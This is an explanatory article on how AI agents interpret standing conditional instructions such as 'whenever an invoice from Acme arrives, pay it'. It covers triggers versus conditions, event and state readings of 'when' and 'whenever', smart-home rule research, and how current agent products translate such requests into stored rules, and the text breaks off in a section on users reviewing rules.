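# How AI agents should interpret standing conditional instructions

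## What a standing conditional instruction is and what it leaves unsaid

A standing conditional instruction tells an agent to do something every time a certain thing happens. For example, a person (the giver) might tell an agent, "Whenever an invoice from Acme arrives, pay it." The agent here is software that can read the giver's email and move the giver's money. The giver states the instruction once, and the agent applies it for months or years to invoices that didn't exist when it was given. Email filters have used such instructions for decades, smart-home hubs use them too, and assistants built on large language models now accept them in ordinary English.

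*Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more loosely, for any statement by which a user changes or prescribes a system's behaviour "under certain circumstances". Its dataset of some 2,400 dialogues includes both preferences, such as a liking for Persian food, and instructions that trigger an action, such as searching for hotels whenever the user books tickets to an event. In the narrower sense that matters for an agent acting on its own, a standing instruction is a request that someone gives once to cover many later occasions, and it always has a trigger, which is the event or situation that sets off the action.

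### The parts of the instruction

The Acme instruction has six parts. The giver has supplied three of them, and even those need some interpreting.

| Part | What the giver said | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An invoice from Acme arrives | Whether a quotation or a payment reminder is an invoice; whether "from Acme" covers a billing firm that Acme hires |
| Condition | Nothing | Whether there is an upper limit, or a need for a matching order |
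| Action | Pay it | From which account, on what day, and whether to pay a disputed item |
| Occurrence | Every time ("whenever") | Whether two copies of one invoice make one occasion or two |
| Duration | Nothing | When the instruction lapses |
| Purpose | Nothing | What the giver hopes to gain by prompt payment |

A condition is a further test that has to hold when the trigger occurs, such as "only if it is under $500". Rule software gives a missing condition a fixed meaning. In Home Assistant, a program for running smart homes, conditions are optional, and its *Automation conditions* page explains that without them the actions run whenever a trigger starts the automation. But most bookkeepers given the Acme instruction would probably stop and ask about an invoice for fifty times the usual amount. So a missing condition can mean either "no limits" or "the usual limits, which I didn't bother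 to list", and the wording is the same in both cases.

The word "when" can leave unclear whether an instruction applies to one occurrence or to every occurrence. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), a paper on a robot control system, describes a robot with the instruction "When a green bowl appears, put the spoon in it". The robot waits while a purple bowl and then an orange one appear, then puts the spoon in the green one when it arrives. The demonstration ends there, so it is unclear whether a second green bowl should have made the robot act again. With "whenever", it clearly should, but the agent's record-keeping becomes harder, as some notation shows.

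Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (SLM stands for small language model), study prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention at the right later moment without a fresh request. They write each intention as a triple $(\varphi, \alpha, \sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the trigger, $\alpha$ the action and $\sigma$ a status: pending, done or canceled. If $P_t$ is the agent's store of intentions at step $t$ and $V_t$ the evidence it has by then, the actions it ought to carry out, the due set, are

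$$D_t^{*} = \{\alpha \mid (\varphi,\alpha,\sigma) \in P_t,\ \sigma = \text{pending},\ V_t \models \varphi\}$$

In words, an action is due if its intention is still pending and the evidence satisfies the trigger. Once the agent has acted, the software normally marks the intention as done. This works for "remind me when the portal opens", but with the Acme instruction the agent would pay the first invoice, mark the intention as done and ignore the second invoice. If the intention instead stays pending after each firing (an occasion on which the agent treats the trigger as met and starts the action), payment of the first invoice is due again at the next step, because that invoice is still in the inbox and still satisfies the trigger. To follow a "whenever" instruction, the agent therefore needs a record of which invoices it has already dealt with, and that record isn't part of the instruction.

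Duration and purpose are easy to overlook because ordinary speech so often leaves them out. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation, defines a mandate as a record of the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints under which an agent may act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. The Acme instruction specifies a scope and little else. Because it has no stated duration, it will remain in force until the person who gave it remembers to cancel it.

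The missing purpose matters because it affects how the agent should handle an invoice. If the giver wants to avoid late fees, an invoice due in sixty days can wait, and one with a wrong total can go back to Acme for correction. If the giver wants to keep a nervous supplier delivering, the agent should pay early and perhaps overlook a small mistake. Software rarely prompts users to state their purpose. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user who sets up a task that responds to an event reviews a trigger, a condition and a prompt. The user can write a purpose into the prompt, but there is no separate field to remind them to.

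### How it differs from its neighbours

"Pay this invoice" is a one-off request. Whoever gives it is looking at the invoice, or at least knows which one it is, and the request ends once the agent has paid. If the agent misreads the request, the mistake affects only one payment.

"Never pay without asking" is a standing prohibition. Like the Acme instruction, it lasts and covers cases the giver has not seen, but it does not trigger any action. An agent that does nothing all year obeys the prohibition but misses twelve Acme payments. An agent given both instructions should presumably ask the giver about each Acme invoice when it arrives, although neither instruction alone requires this.

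"I like aisle seats" is a standing preference. It applies when someone asks for a flight, and it fills in a detail of that request. Most of the instructions Moghe and colleagues collected work this way. Each user in their data has a profile of about ten stored instructions, of which about two are relevant to the current conversation, and the model has to pick those out and turn them into calls to a booking service. If the user's current request contradicts the profile, the model should follow the request. That rule is sensible, but it only helps when there is a current request. When an Acme invoice arrives at three in the morning, the person who gave the instruction isn't asking for anything, so the agent has only their stored sentence to work from.

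People mix these kinds freely when they delegate, so the agent has to interpret what they say in order to sort them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes a travel assistant that has to sort its user's wishes into three places. Watching for trips and booking them becomes a standing intention, the spending limit and the ban on booking without confirmation become policy, and a liking for punctuality goes into the user's profile. The paper counts this translation among the first places where delegation can fail. An agent that treats "I hate being late" as a trigger might rebook its user onto an earlier train every time a delay comes up, when the user only meant a preference between trains.

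### Deciding before the cases are known

The central difficulty with standing instructions is that the giver decides before the cases arise. Someone who tells an agent to pay Acme's invoices probably has in mind something like a monthly bill of around $400 for printer supplies. If Acme then sends a $4,000 invoice for a year's supplies in advance, at a discount, the instruction's wording covers it. It is unclear whether the giver's decision does, because the giver never considered such a case.

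With a one-off request, the agent can often just ask about anything unclear. The giver of a standing instruction is usually away, which is much of the appeal. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes giving one of OpenAI's agents a "standing assignment" to watch an internet bill, which it keeps doing after the user closes the app. The agent can still send a question, and sometimes it should, but if it asks about every invoice, the giver is left with most of the work they wanted to avoid.

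The giver could say more at the start. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes that people state in advance the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of what the agent may do, and the values and commitments it should weigh when "local rules underdetermine the case". The paper adds that this achieves little unless some mechanism, such as a software sandbox or a monitor that brings a person back in, makes the agent responsive to what they state. The effort may well be worthwhile for a hospital or a bank, but it is out of proportion for Acme's printer-supplies bill, because writing a page of instructions would take longer than paying the bill. Most givers will keep giving one-sentence instructions, and the agent will have to fill in the rest from context.

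The permission behind a standing instruction can also lapse over time. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry stored information from one session to the next, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe a stored trigger as a commitment to act under a condition, and point out that an action the user authorised last week may no longer be permitted today. Of the 435 works they coded, only 72 deal with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 have any mechanism for rolling back a bad action. This gap is worrying for payments, which leave the agent's control once sent and often can't be literally undone.

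### Rule engines and interpreting agents

Two different kinds of software can carry out the Acme instruction. A rule engine executes a trigger-action rule, an "if this, then that" statement, exactly as written. IFTTT, a web service that links apps and devices, takes its name from the phrase. Mail servers can filter messages at delivery with rules written in a language called Sieve. Guenther and Showalter's 2008 standard for the language, *Sieve*, left variables and loops out of the base version and provided no way to call outside programs, so that it would suit servers whose users aren't allowed to run their own programs. Smart-home hubs are a little more capable but work on the same principle. A trigger starts the automation, the software checks any conditions, and the actions run if those conditions are met.

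A rule engine handling Acme's invoices might pay the amount shown whenever the sender is billing@acme.example and the subject line contains "invoice". It would pay on a reminder with the subject "Your invoice is overdue", even if the payment had gone through the day before. It would also ignore a valid invoice from Acme's new billing address. These mistakes are stupid but consistent, so if the person who gave the instruction tries the rule on a reminder in the first week, they will know how it treats such reminders until somebody edits it.

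Each time the instruction fires, a language-model agent receives the saved prompt, which is the stored text of the instruction, along with the new email. It can connect the reminder with yesterday's payment and leave it alone, or recognise Acme under a new address. The same flexibility lets it make mistakes that no rule engine could, such as taking a quotation for a bill or holding back a genuine invoice because the layout looks odd. It may also treat two similar emails differently on different days, so a successful trial in the first week is weaker evidence about the tenth than it would be with a rule engine. The risk with a rule engine lies mostly in how the giver wrote the rule, but with a language model much of it lies in how the agent interprets each case, where the giver is less likely to see it.

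The division is less clear in actual products. OpenAI lets a Gmail task respond to every new message or only to those that match a sender or subject, so a fixed filter can limit which messages the model reads. If the filter matched only Acme's old address, the model would never see an invoice from the new one, even though it could recognise it.

### Agents with access to email and payments

All this has quickly become a practical matter. Meta released its Muse agent on 8 September 2026. Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026) reported that it could send emails, sell a car and book travel for its user, and that there were concerns inside the company about how it handled sensitive data. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that six weeks after the release, more than 10 million people in the United States and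 Canada had set one up. It adds that a quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Those figures cover all purchases, so they don't show how many came from standing instructions.

OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, followed at the end of September. Users give a Dot a goal and limit what it may do alone, and it works in the background and contacts them when it needs something (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Users still approve every purchase, Keverenge notes, which should prevent many wrong payments if they read what they approve. But approval doesn't help when the agent misses a bill, because the user gets no request to approve.

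### Five ways to go wrong

Ding and colleagues divide the failures of triggers into two: the agent acts when it should have held back, or it fails to act when it should have. Tests of agents often use the same division and speak of false alarms and misses. It is a good way to count errors and a poor way to fix them, since an agent that pays twice needs a better record of its payments, while an agent that pays under an instruction the giver has outgrown needs some way to notice that things have changed. Both show up in the count as false alarms. Sorting by cause gives five kinds of error:

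- **Misreading the trigger.** Acme sends a quotation for next year's supplies, and the agent takes it for an invoice and pays it.
- **Missing the trigger.** A genuine invoice arrives in the middle of a busy morning's email, and the agent never acts on it.
- **Firing too often.** Acme sends the same invoice again with a reminder, and the agent pays a second time.
- **Applying the rule to a case the giver did not mean it for.** Acme bills the giver for a $9,000 printer that went back to the warehouse last week, and the agent pays because the document is, after all, an invoice from Acme.
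- **Applying the rule after it has gone stale.** The giver switched to another supplier in March and forgot about the instruction, and in June the agent pays Acme for a renewal that nobody wanted.

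## Events, states and the meaning of whenever

An invoice from Acme arrives at a single moment, but it can then sit unpaid in the inbox for weeks. An agent told to act "whenever an invoice arrives" acts at that moment. If the instruction said "whenever there is an unpaid invoice", the condition would hold for as long as an invoice was unpaid. The agent would have to work out when to act during that time, how often, and whether the three old invoices already in the inbox count. People often don't notice which kind of condition they have written. Smart-home researchers have studied the resulting mistakes for more than a decade, and much of what they found applies to any agent that takes instructions in ordinary language.

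### Moments, stretches and lasting effects

An event trigger, such as a door opening, occurs at a moment, while a state trigger, such as a door being open, holds over a stretch of time. In *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming*, a doctoral thesis on how non-programmers understand trigger-action rules, Andrao (2025) credits Huang and Cakmak (2015) with first pointing out that users often confuse the two. Andrao gives the example of a rule that switches on the light if someone is in the kitchen and it is dark outside. The light could come on when someone walks into the kitchen after dark, or when it gets dark while someone is already cooking there. Most people would presumably want both, but someone who pictures only the first may be surprised by the second.

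Huang and Cakmak also sorted actions by how long they last. An instantaneous action, such as sending an email, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing coffee, runs for a while and stops by itself. A sustained action, such as turning on the heating, leaves something changed until a person or another instruction changes it back.

The action in an instruction often shows whether the giver meant the trigger as a state or an event. Two of Andrao's test sentences share the trigger "it rains". "While it rains, keep the umbrella open" applies for the whole shower, and "when it rains, close the window immediately" applies when the rain starts. Most readers could probably tell these apart even without "while" and "when", because closing a window takes only a moment. The meaning is less clear when the action doesn't fit the trigger. "While it's raining, text me" joins a state to an instantaneous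 action, and it could mean one text at the start or a text every few minutes.

### One heating instruction, four readings

Suppose someone tells an agent, "When it is below 18 degrees and I am home, turn on the heating." Both conditions are states. For simplicity, the thermometer is outside, so the heating doesn't affect it, and nobody operates the heating by hand. The table shows what happens over one day under four readings of the instruction.

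| Time | What happens | Temperature drops below 18° while giver is home | Giver comes home while it is below 18° | Both become true | For as long as both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Giver, at home, saves the instruction; 15° | Off | Off | Off | Turns on |
| 08:30 | Giver leaves; 16° | Off | Off | Off | Turns off |
| 17:30 | Giver returns; 20° | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 19:00 | Temperature drops below 18° | Turns on | Off | Turns on | Turns on |
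| 21:00 | Giver goes out; 14° | On | Off | On | Turns off |
| 23:00 | Giver returns; 12° | On | Turns on | On (fires again) | Turns on |

The first two readings each turn one half of the sentence into an event and keep the other as a condition. They give the giver very different evenings, with heating from seven o'clock in one case and from eleven in the other. Under the "both become true" reading, the agent fires when the description as a whole changes from false to true, whichever half changes last. If $C$ stands for "it is below 18 degrees", $H$ for "the giver is home", and an upward arrow for the moment at which something becomes true, then

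$$\uparrow(C \land H) \;=\; (\uparrow C \land H)\ \lor\ (C \land \uparrow H)$$

So under this reading, the agent acts whenever it would act under either of the first two. For an instruction to turn the heating on, this is probably closest to what the person who gave it meant.

The giver never mentioned turning the heating off, and the agent does so only under the last reading. Under the first and third, the heating stays on while the house is empty between nine and eleven, and under the second it would stay on the next time the giver went out. An agent that takes the instruction literally does nothing wrong by leaving it on. But the words "and I am home" suggest that the giver doesn't want to heat an empty house, which is a fairly good reason to read the instruction as covering the end of the state as well as its start.

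The first row covers the case where the state already holds when the giver sets up the instruction. Rule software usually does nothing. Home Assistant's *Automation triggers* explains that a trigger reacts at a specific moment, "not while something is true", so if a door is already open when the user saves a rule about it opening, the rule won't run until the door has closed and opened again. In *Automation Sensor Check Logic*, a thread on the Home Assistant forum, users explain that a temperature trigger likewise fires only when the reading crosses the threshold. An agent that copied this behaviour would leave the house unheated on the morning that presumably prompted the instruction.

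One suggestion in that thread is to fire on any change in temperature and then check, as a condition, whether the reading is past the limit. This would catch the cold morning as soon as the thermometer moved by a tenth of a degree, but it would also fire dozens of times a day. That would be harmless if the action were to turn on heating that is already on, and maddening if it were to send an email. Restarts cause similar trouble because the front door may already be open when the software comes back up. In another thread, *Automation state trigger that evaluates if HA restarts*, a user deals with this by adding the restart as a second trigger, with the open door as a condition.

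A simpler option for a language-model agent is to check the current situation when it receives the instruction. If it is already cold and the giver is at home, the agent can turn on the heating or ask whether to. It should ask about Acme's invoices, because the giver may already have arranged to pay the three in the inbox some other way.

Even under the last reading in the table, the agent should probably act only when the state begins and when it ends, rather than for as long as it holds. *Automations #1*, a Home Assistant forum guide, argues that a rule that always fires would prevent the user from intervening. If the giver turns the heating off at eight because the house is full of guests, a controller that enforces the state would turn it straight back on, while one that acts only on changes would leave it off until the next change.

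### Two events joined by "and"

In a fifth reading, both halves are events, and the agent acts only if the temperature drops below 18 degrees at the moment the giver walks in. It would never act on the day in the table. If each event happened once a day at a random second, independently of the other, the two would fall in the same second about once in 237 years. If they only had to fall in the same minute, that would happen about once in four years.

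People nonetheless write rules like this. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, use an example from Huang and Cakmak in which someone wants an email each time they get to work on time. The rule is "If I arrive at work and it is 9am". On a strict reading, it sends the email only if the person arrives at exactly 9am. If they arrive ten minutes early, they are surely on time, but they get no email.

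A human reader repairs this without noticing. They still treat arriving as an event, but they read "it is 9am" as the state "it is not yet past nine", and the rule works. This changes the condition's meaning as well as its type. The reader infers the new state, which isn't in the sentence, from knowing why anyone would want such an email. A language model can often make the same inference, but a rule engine can't.

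Platforms deal with the problem by limiting what people can write, commonly to one trigger plus conditions. *SHACR* (2026), a paper on conflicts between smart-home rules, gives a temperature falling below a threshold as a typical trigger and a home being in "Away" or "Night" mode as a typical condition. This format rules out instructions that require two events to coincide, but it forces the user to choose which half is the trigger, and the table shows how much that choice matters. To get the "both become true" reading, the user needs two triggers, one for each change, and a check that both states hold whenever either trigger fires.

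Palekar and colleagues also advise against rules that join two states, such as "if the door is open and the light is on". Such a rule could fire once, when both become true, or continuously while both stay true, and users have no clear idea which to expect. This advice seems sensible for someone designing a fill-in form, but an agent that accepts ordinary sentences can't follow it. People will go on saying "when it's cold and I'm home", and the agent has to choose an interpretation or ask.

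### How often people get rules wrong

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) identifies ten classes of bug and groups them under control flow, timing and inaccurate user expectations. In a flipped trigger, the user specifies an event where the rule needs a state, or the reverse. In repeated triggering, a rule that orders a pizza if the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop, for example, orders many pizzas because the user is still within a mile at the next check. In a missing reversal, nothing undoes an earlier action, as when the heating is left on in an empty house.

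The researchers showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of which contained one of these bugs. Each participant saw rules in one of three formats, which joined two events, two states, or an event and a state. For most of the ten classes of bug, participants found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it contained the bug. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that users will catch a misreading by checking the rule before they save it.

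Palekar and colleagues asked instead whether products stop users from making such mistakes. They compiled nine classes of error from earlier research. Two researchers tried example rules on the January 2019 versions of eight commercial interfaces, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home, IFTTT and Zapier.

| Class of error | Example | Interfaces that allow it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of action reversal | Lights go on at 6 p.m. and no rule turns them off | 8 |
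| Feature interaction | One rule locks the doors at night, another unlocks them when someone comes home | 8 |
| Feature chaining | One rule sends an email that sets off another rule | 6 |
| Event + event | "I arrive at work and it is 9am" | 0 |
| State + state | "The door is open and the light is on" | 0 |
| Missing trigger | The porch light goes off at 11 p.m. although its owner is still out | 3 |
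| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors but not the basement | 6 |
| Secrecy violation | A rule posts private messages publicly | 8 |
| Integrity violation | A stranger's Instagram photo turns on a light | 7 |

The zeros overstate how well the interfaces prevented errors. Only two of the eight, Stringify and SmartRules, actually prevented the event-event and state-state errors. Stringify displayed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule, and SmartRules kept events and states separate as users built rules. The other six lacked the features needed to write these rules. None of the eight addressed the remaining seven classes of error, most of which depend on what the user wanted, such as whether a light should stay on after 6 p.m.

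The study examined software without involving users, so its counts show which errors were possible in 2019 but not how common they were. The classes are still useful because they differ in how software can detect them. Software can detect an event-event rule from its form alone. It can detect a missing reversal by comparing the rule with what other users have written. Palekar and colleagues suggest that it then offer the other half of the rule, though they warn that users tire of prompts. A missing trigger can't be detected from the rule alone.

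### Wording that helps

One simple remedy is to use different words for events and states. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, gave thirty students with no programming experience six smart-home scenarios and asked what the rules in each would do. For each student, half the rules used the usual "if ... then" form and half used the form "when [event] while [states] then [actions]". The students answered 79% of the questions correctly with the "when ... while" form and 64% with the "if ... then" form. Both forms showed events and states in different colours, so the gain did not come only from being able to tell them apart.

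The study also tested whether it helps to explain that the software checks its rules in a repeating cycle. Overall this made little difference (76% against 68%, which could easily be due to chance). It seemed to matter more in the two scenarios with bugs, one of which involved repeated triggering. With "if ... then" rules, 7 of the 15 students who had read the fuller explanation got the buggy scenario right, compared with 2 of the 15 who had not. These numbers are small, but guessing among the four possible answers would be expected to give about 4 correct out of 15.

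Writing a rule is harder than reading one. *SENSATION* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that gives users three boxes to fill in. "Do" takes the actions, "when" takes exactly one event, and "while" takes any number of states. The study compared it with EFESTO-5W, an earlier tool that accepts both events and states without distinguishing them. The analysis covered 38 students, who wrote rules for four tasks in both tools. They scored 2 points for a correct rule, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a failure.

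On a simple task with one event and no states, both tools averaged 1.74. On a task about opening the front door automatically as the user approaches, SENSATION averaged 1.05 and EFESTO-5W 0.66. On a task about keeping rain out of the house while the user is away, SENSATION averaged 0.70 and EFESTO-5W 0.34. The boxes helped where the distinction between events and states mattered. Even with them, the students fell far short of a correct rule on the rain task, although they were mostly comfortable with technology and rated their programming experience at about 5 out of 10.

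The remaining task was "With the alarm on, there must be no open windows." A correct solution must treat the alarm as both an event (somebody switches it on while a window is open) and a state (somebody opens a window while it is on). With SENSATION, 23 students got it right and 15 failed. With EFESTO-5W, only 9 got it right, but 27 more got it partly right, usually by covering only the event or only the state. The average scores were almost identical. Many of the students found the task ambiguous, understandably, because the sentence describes how things should be but not what to do about it.

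The most detailed evidence on individual words comes from Andrao's study of 85 Italian non-programmers. In the first part, they chose one rule from each of several pairs that differed only in the opening conjunction. They generally preferred "when" to "if" for events and "while" to "if" for states. In the second part, they saw a scenario and a rule, and classed the trigger as momentary or prolonged, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The verb was always in the plain present, as in "it rains".

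| Kind of trigger | Conjunction | Correctly classed |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "as soon as" | 93.8% |
| Event | "if" | 64.0% |
| Event | "when" | 42.8% |
| State | "while" | 95.1% |
| State | "as long as" | 92.8% |
| State | "if" | 50.0% |

"When" did worse than "if", and worse than guessing, although it was the word people had preferred for events. This result may overstate the confusion. Rain lasts, so a participant could class "when it rains" as prolonged and still expect the window to close only once. The results are for the Italian words *quando*, *appena*, *se*, *mentre* and *finché*, which don't match their English counterparts exactly, but differences of thirty to fifty percentage points are unlikely to be due to translation.

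The verb also matters. Changing "it rains" to "it starts to rain" raised the preference for "when" over "if" from 63% to 75%, and led people to prefer "as soon as" to "when". The second part of the study didn't test these more specific verbs, so it is unclear how much "when it starts to rain" would improve on the 42.8%.

### Reading rules an agent could adopt

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people reading rules that researchers wrote, whereas an agent has to work out what people mean by instructions they wrote themselves. Keywords alone are a poor guide to that meaning. Andrao describes RuleBot, a chatbot that found triggers by looking for "if", "while" and "when" in what users typed. In its first trial, with ten participants, 20 of the 40 rules it produced contained a confusion between an event and a state.

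The studies are more directly useful for the agent's reply. When an agent confirms an instruction in its own words, it should say "as soon as" for events and "as long as" for states, because people understand those phrases correctly more than nine times in ten. For the heating, it might write: "I'll turn it on as soon as it's below 18 and you're home, and off when you leave or it warms up. It's 15 now, so shall I start?" The person who gave the instruction can then quickly see whether the agent misunderstood it.

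An agent also has to notice when an instruction needs confirming. In late 2023, Andrao gave GPT-4 34 ambiguous home rules and asked for working code, which two researchers judged correct in 94% of cases. When asked separately to look for ambiguities in the same rules, the model listed 237, including 11 about when an action should end and 9 about the timing of triggers. Its code had left 159 of the 237 unresolved. Current models are far stronger, but it is probably still true that code can be correct for one reading of a rule without doing what the person who gave it wanted, and that a model may find the other readings only if it looks for them before saving the instruction.

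When a person's instruction uses "when", the agent should not assume from that word alone that it refers to an event or a state. Andrao's figures support this. The agent can decide from the verb ("starts to rain" or "is raining") and from the action, as in the umbrella and window examples. If "when" introduces several states joined by "and", the agent should act when the combination becomes true. This last rule is a proposal, although it matches how Home Assistant treats a joint trigger.

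"Whenever" leaves the same question open and adds that the instruction applies every time. The natural proposal is that the agent acts once per stretch in which the description is true, and again only after it has stopped being true and become true again. In the table, the agent would act at 19:00 and 23:00. None of these studies tested "whenever". If a second Acme invoice arrives before the agent has paid the first, "there is an unpaid invoice" has been true throughout, so the agent has to count stretches for each invoice rather than for the whole inbox.

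There is strong evidence that "while" and "as long as" mark a state. It is less certain what an agent should do when the state ends. A reasonable proposal is that the agent should then undo a sustained action. Given "while I'm home, heat the house", it would turn the heating off when the user leaves. It would carry out an instantaneous action once, when the state begins.

The word "if" says very little about whether an instruction refers to an event or a state. Participants did no better than guessing when it introduced a state, and designers of rule editors disagree about how to use it. Andrao describes one editor that shows "if" before states, while Brackenbury and colleagues used it for events. The following two readings are proposals. Where another word already supplies the trigger, as in "when an invoice arrives, pay it if it's under $500", the agent can safely treat the "if" part as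 a condition. Where "if" appears on its own, as in "if it rains, close the window", it is probably best read as "when".

None of these studies provides evidence on "once". In "once I'm home, turn on the heating", it most likely means that the agent should act one time, as soon as the giver is home, or right away if the giver is home already. But if Acme bills every month, someone who writes "once an invoice arrives from Acme, pay it" probably wants every invoice paid as soon as it arrives, so it is worth asking.

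## How current agents set up and run a standing instruction

Most current products handle a standing instruction in the same seven steps. The user writes a request in plain words, and a model translates it into stored fields, such as a trigger, a condition and a prompt. The user reviews the result. The software then waits until it judges that the trigger has occurred, starts a run, carries out the action, and reports back.

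The meaning can shift at any of these steps. On OpenAI's help page for scheduled tasks, a user asks ChatGPT, "Let me know when my package is delivered," and ChatGPT confirms that it will check Gmail every hour. The user may therefore hear an hour or so after the delivery, and only if the courier sends an email. That is fine for most packages, but the same change would matter if the user had asked for an alert about a burst pipe.

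### From a sentence to stored fields

Researchers worked on the translation step well before large language models. Quirk, Mooney and Galley (2015), in *Language to Code*, collected 114,408 IFTTT rules with the descriptions users had published for them. They trained classifiers to predict a rule's parts from the words of its description. Every rule had exactly one trigger and one action, but the descriptions often didn't make clear what either was. Some were as terse as "Instagram to Facebook", and one read "2Mrl14". Users had also written them after building the rules, as titles for something that already worked.

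According to *Interactive Semantic Parsing for If-Then Recipes via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), human annotators had found about 80% of the recipe descriptions ambiguous or incomplete, and the reported results for several later systems covered only the clear 20%. Good scores from that period are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle ordinary requests. The 2018 paper proposed a parser that asks the user for clarification, which is still a good approach.

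Agents still handle clear requests better than vague ones. *FARM* (Badalov and Yoon, 2026) describes a system that writes complete IFTTT rules. It first searches 1,724 triggers and 1,287 actions for likely candidates. A small language model, prompted in four roles, then picks a pair and fills in the fields. The system chose both the right trigger and the right action for 81% of clear requests, such as "When darkness detected, log to spreadsheet", and for 62% of vague ones, such as "track my fitness stuff". A stronger model would probably do better on the clear requests, but it is less obvious what it could do with "track my fitness stuff", which doesn't mention a trigger.

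Those scores cover only the choice of trigger and action. In Badalov and Yoon's example, Alice asks an assistant to notify her when it's going to rain tomorrow. The assistant can pick the right weather trigger and still warn her about the wrong city, or about a drizzle she doesn't care about. On a separate measure, the documentation for the chosen functions supported fewer than half of the details in the rules their system wrote.

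Much higher figures come from Samsung, whose SmartThings platform has hundreds of millions of registered users. Jang (2026), in *Description-Guided Intermediate Representations*, tested a small, cheap model on 100 requests for smart-home routines. The model got 85% right on average when it wrote the platform's deeply nested format, and 98% when it wrote a simpler form that ordinary code then converted. Among other distinctions that matter a great deal for standing instructions, the simpler form separated what starts a routine from what must be true at that moment, and a state from a change of state. For 22 of the 100 requests, the right response was to refuse. An example from the development data is a request to turn off a dehumidifier when the humidity drops, in a home where the dehumidifier can't be turned off remotely.

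Samsung's test requests were written by a language model, because privacy rules kept the company's real user data out of the study. Many people's requests are less tidy than "Turn on Light1 in living room". In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) had 40 people write 233 smart-home reminders in their own words. Their system handled 45.5% of these correctly. After they revised it, it correctly handled 76.7% of the reminders that ten new people wrote. The tasks and scoring differ too much to compare these results directly with Samsung's 98%, but real phrasing probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

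In one of Jang's cases, a request gave a threshold of "25 degrees" without a unit, in a home whose display was set to Fahrenheit. The model helping to develop the system proposed converting 25 to 77, which treats the number as Celsius. Jang instead made it a rule that a number without a unit follows the device's specification. This is predictable, and it works if the device measures in Celsius. If the device measures in Fahrenheit, "turn on the air conditioning above 25 degrees" would cool the house on nearly any day above –4°C. A person would spot the problem at once, because nobody wants air conditioning in freezing weather.

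Automatic checks don't catch mistakes of this kind. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a business product in which a model drafts a plan, then writes the workflow. A checker links each error to a line, and the model fixes those lines, repeating until the workflow passes or the system reaches a retry limit. This works well for catching rules that can't run. But a threshold of 25 is valid in either unit, and a rule that pays quotations as well as invoices would run without errors.

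### Rules with too few triggers

People who write rules by hand often leave out triggers, and a translating model should look for the same mistake. *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) examined 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source program for running smart homes. Each rule lists its triggers and a short program to run when one of them occurs.

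Their tool, TrigGen, infers the triggers a rule needs from its program. It finds every device state that the program reads before changing it, since a change in any of these could alter what the program does. It counts each such change as a necessary trigger and compares the resulting list with the user's. By this test, 77 of the 96 rules (80%) had too few triggers, most often missing one. TrigGen failed on five rules whose programs never mentioned the item that triggered them.

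One user's rule turned on the Christmas lamps when the household's "sleeping" setting switched off, provided the "Christmas" setting was on and nobody was away. This works in the morning. But if the family comes home at six in the evening, "sleeping" is already off, so the rule doesn't run and the lamps stay dark. TrigGen would add the "away" setting as a second trigger.

However, the 80% figure depends on what the users meant. Nandi and Ernst call the lamp rule wrong if its writer wanted the lamps on whenever people were home and awake, but it was right for someone who only wanted to come downstairs to a lit tree. TrigGen in effect applies the "both become true" reading from the heating example to every rule, so 80% is the share of rules missing a trigger that this reading needs. Many of those rules were probably mistakes, but Nandi and Ernst did not ask the people who wrote them.

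An agent can still borrow the method by asking itself, for each condition in an instruction, what should happen if that condition becomes true later. Suppose the giver says, "When an invoice arrives from Acme, pay it if there's enough in the account." An invoice arrives on Monday, when the account is short, and the giver's salary comes in on Tuesday. Under a literal reading, the agent checks the balance only on Monday and never pays that invoice. TrigGen's approach would add the change in the balance as a trigger, which is almost certainly what the giver would want.

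### Reviewing a rule that someone else wrote

Products rely on the person who gave the instruction to catch errors in its translation. OpenAI tells users to review the account, the event, any conditions and the instructions before relying on a task. In SmartThings Pet Care Assistant, which Samsung launched in September 2026 using Jang's system, the user taps "Start care" to accept a whole set of routines at once. If the system fails twice to produce a planned routine, it leaves that one out and goes ahead with the others. A user who expected both a feeding routine and a cooling routine might therefore get only one.

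The best evidence on how well people check rules comes from *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). Thirty people spent a total of 84 hours in a simulated smart home, repairing five sets of rules that were nearly right. The rules had the form "IF [event] WHILE [states] THEN [action]". Ten participants worked without help, and the other twenty used one of two repair tools.

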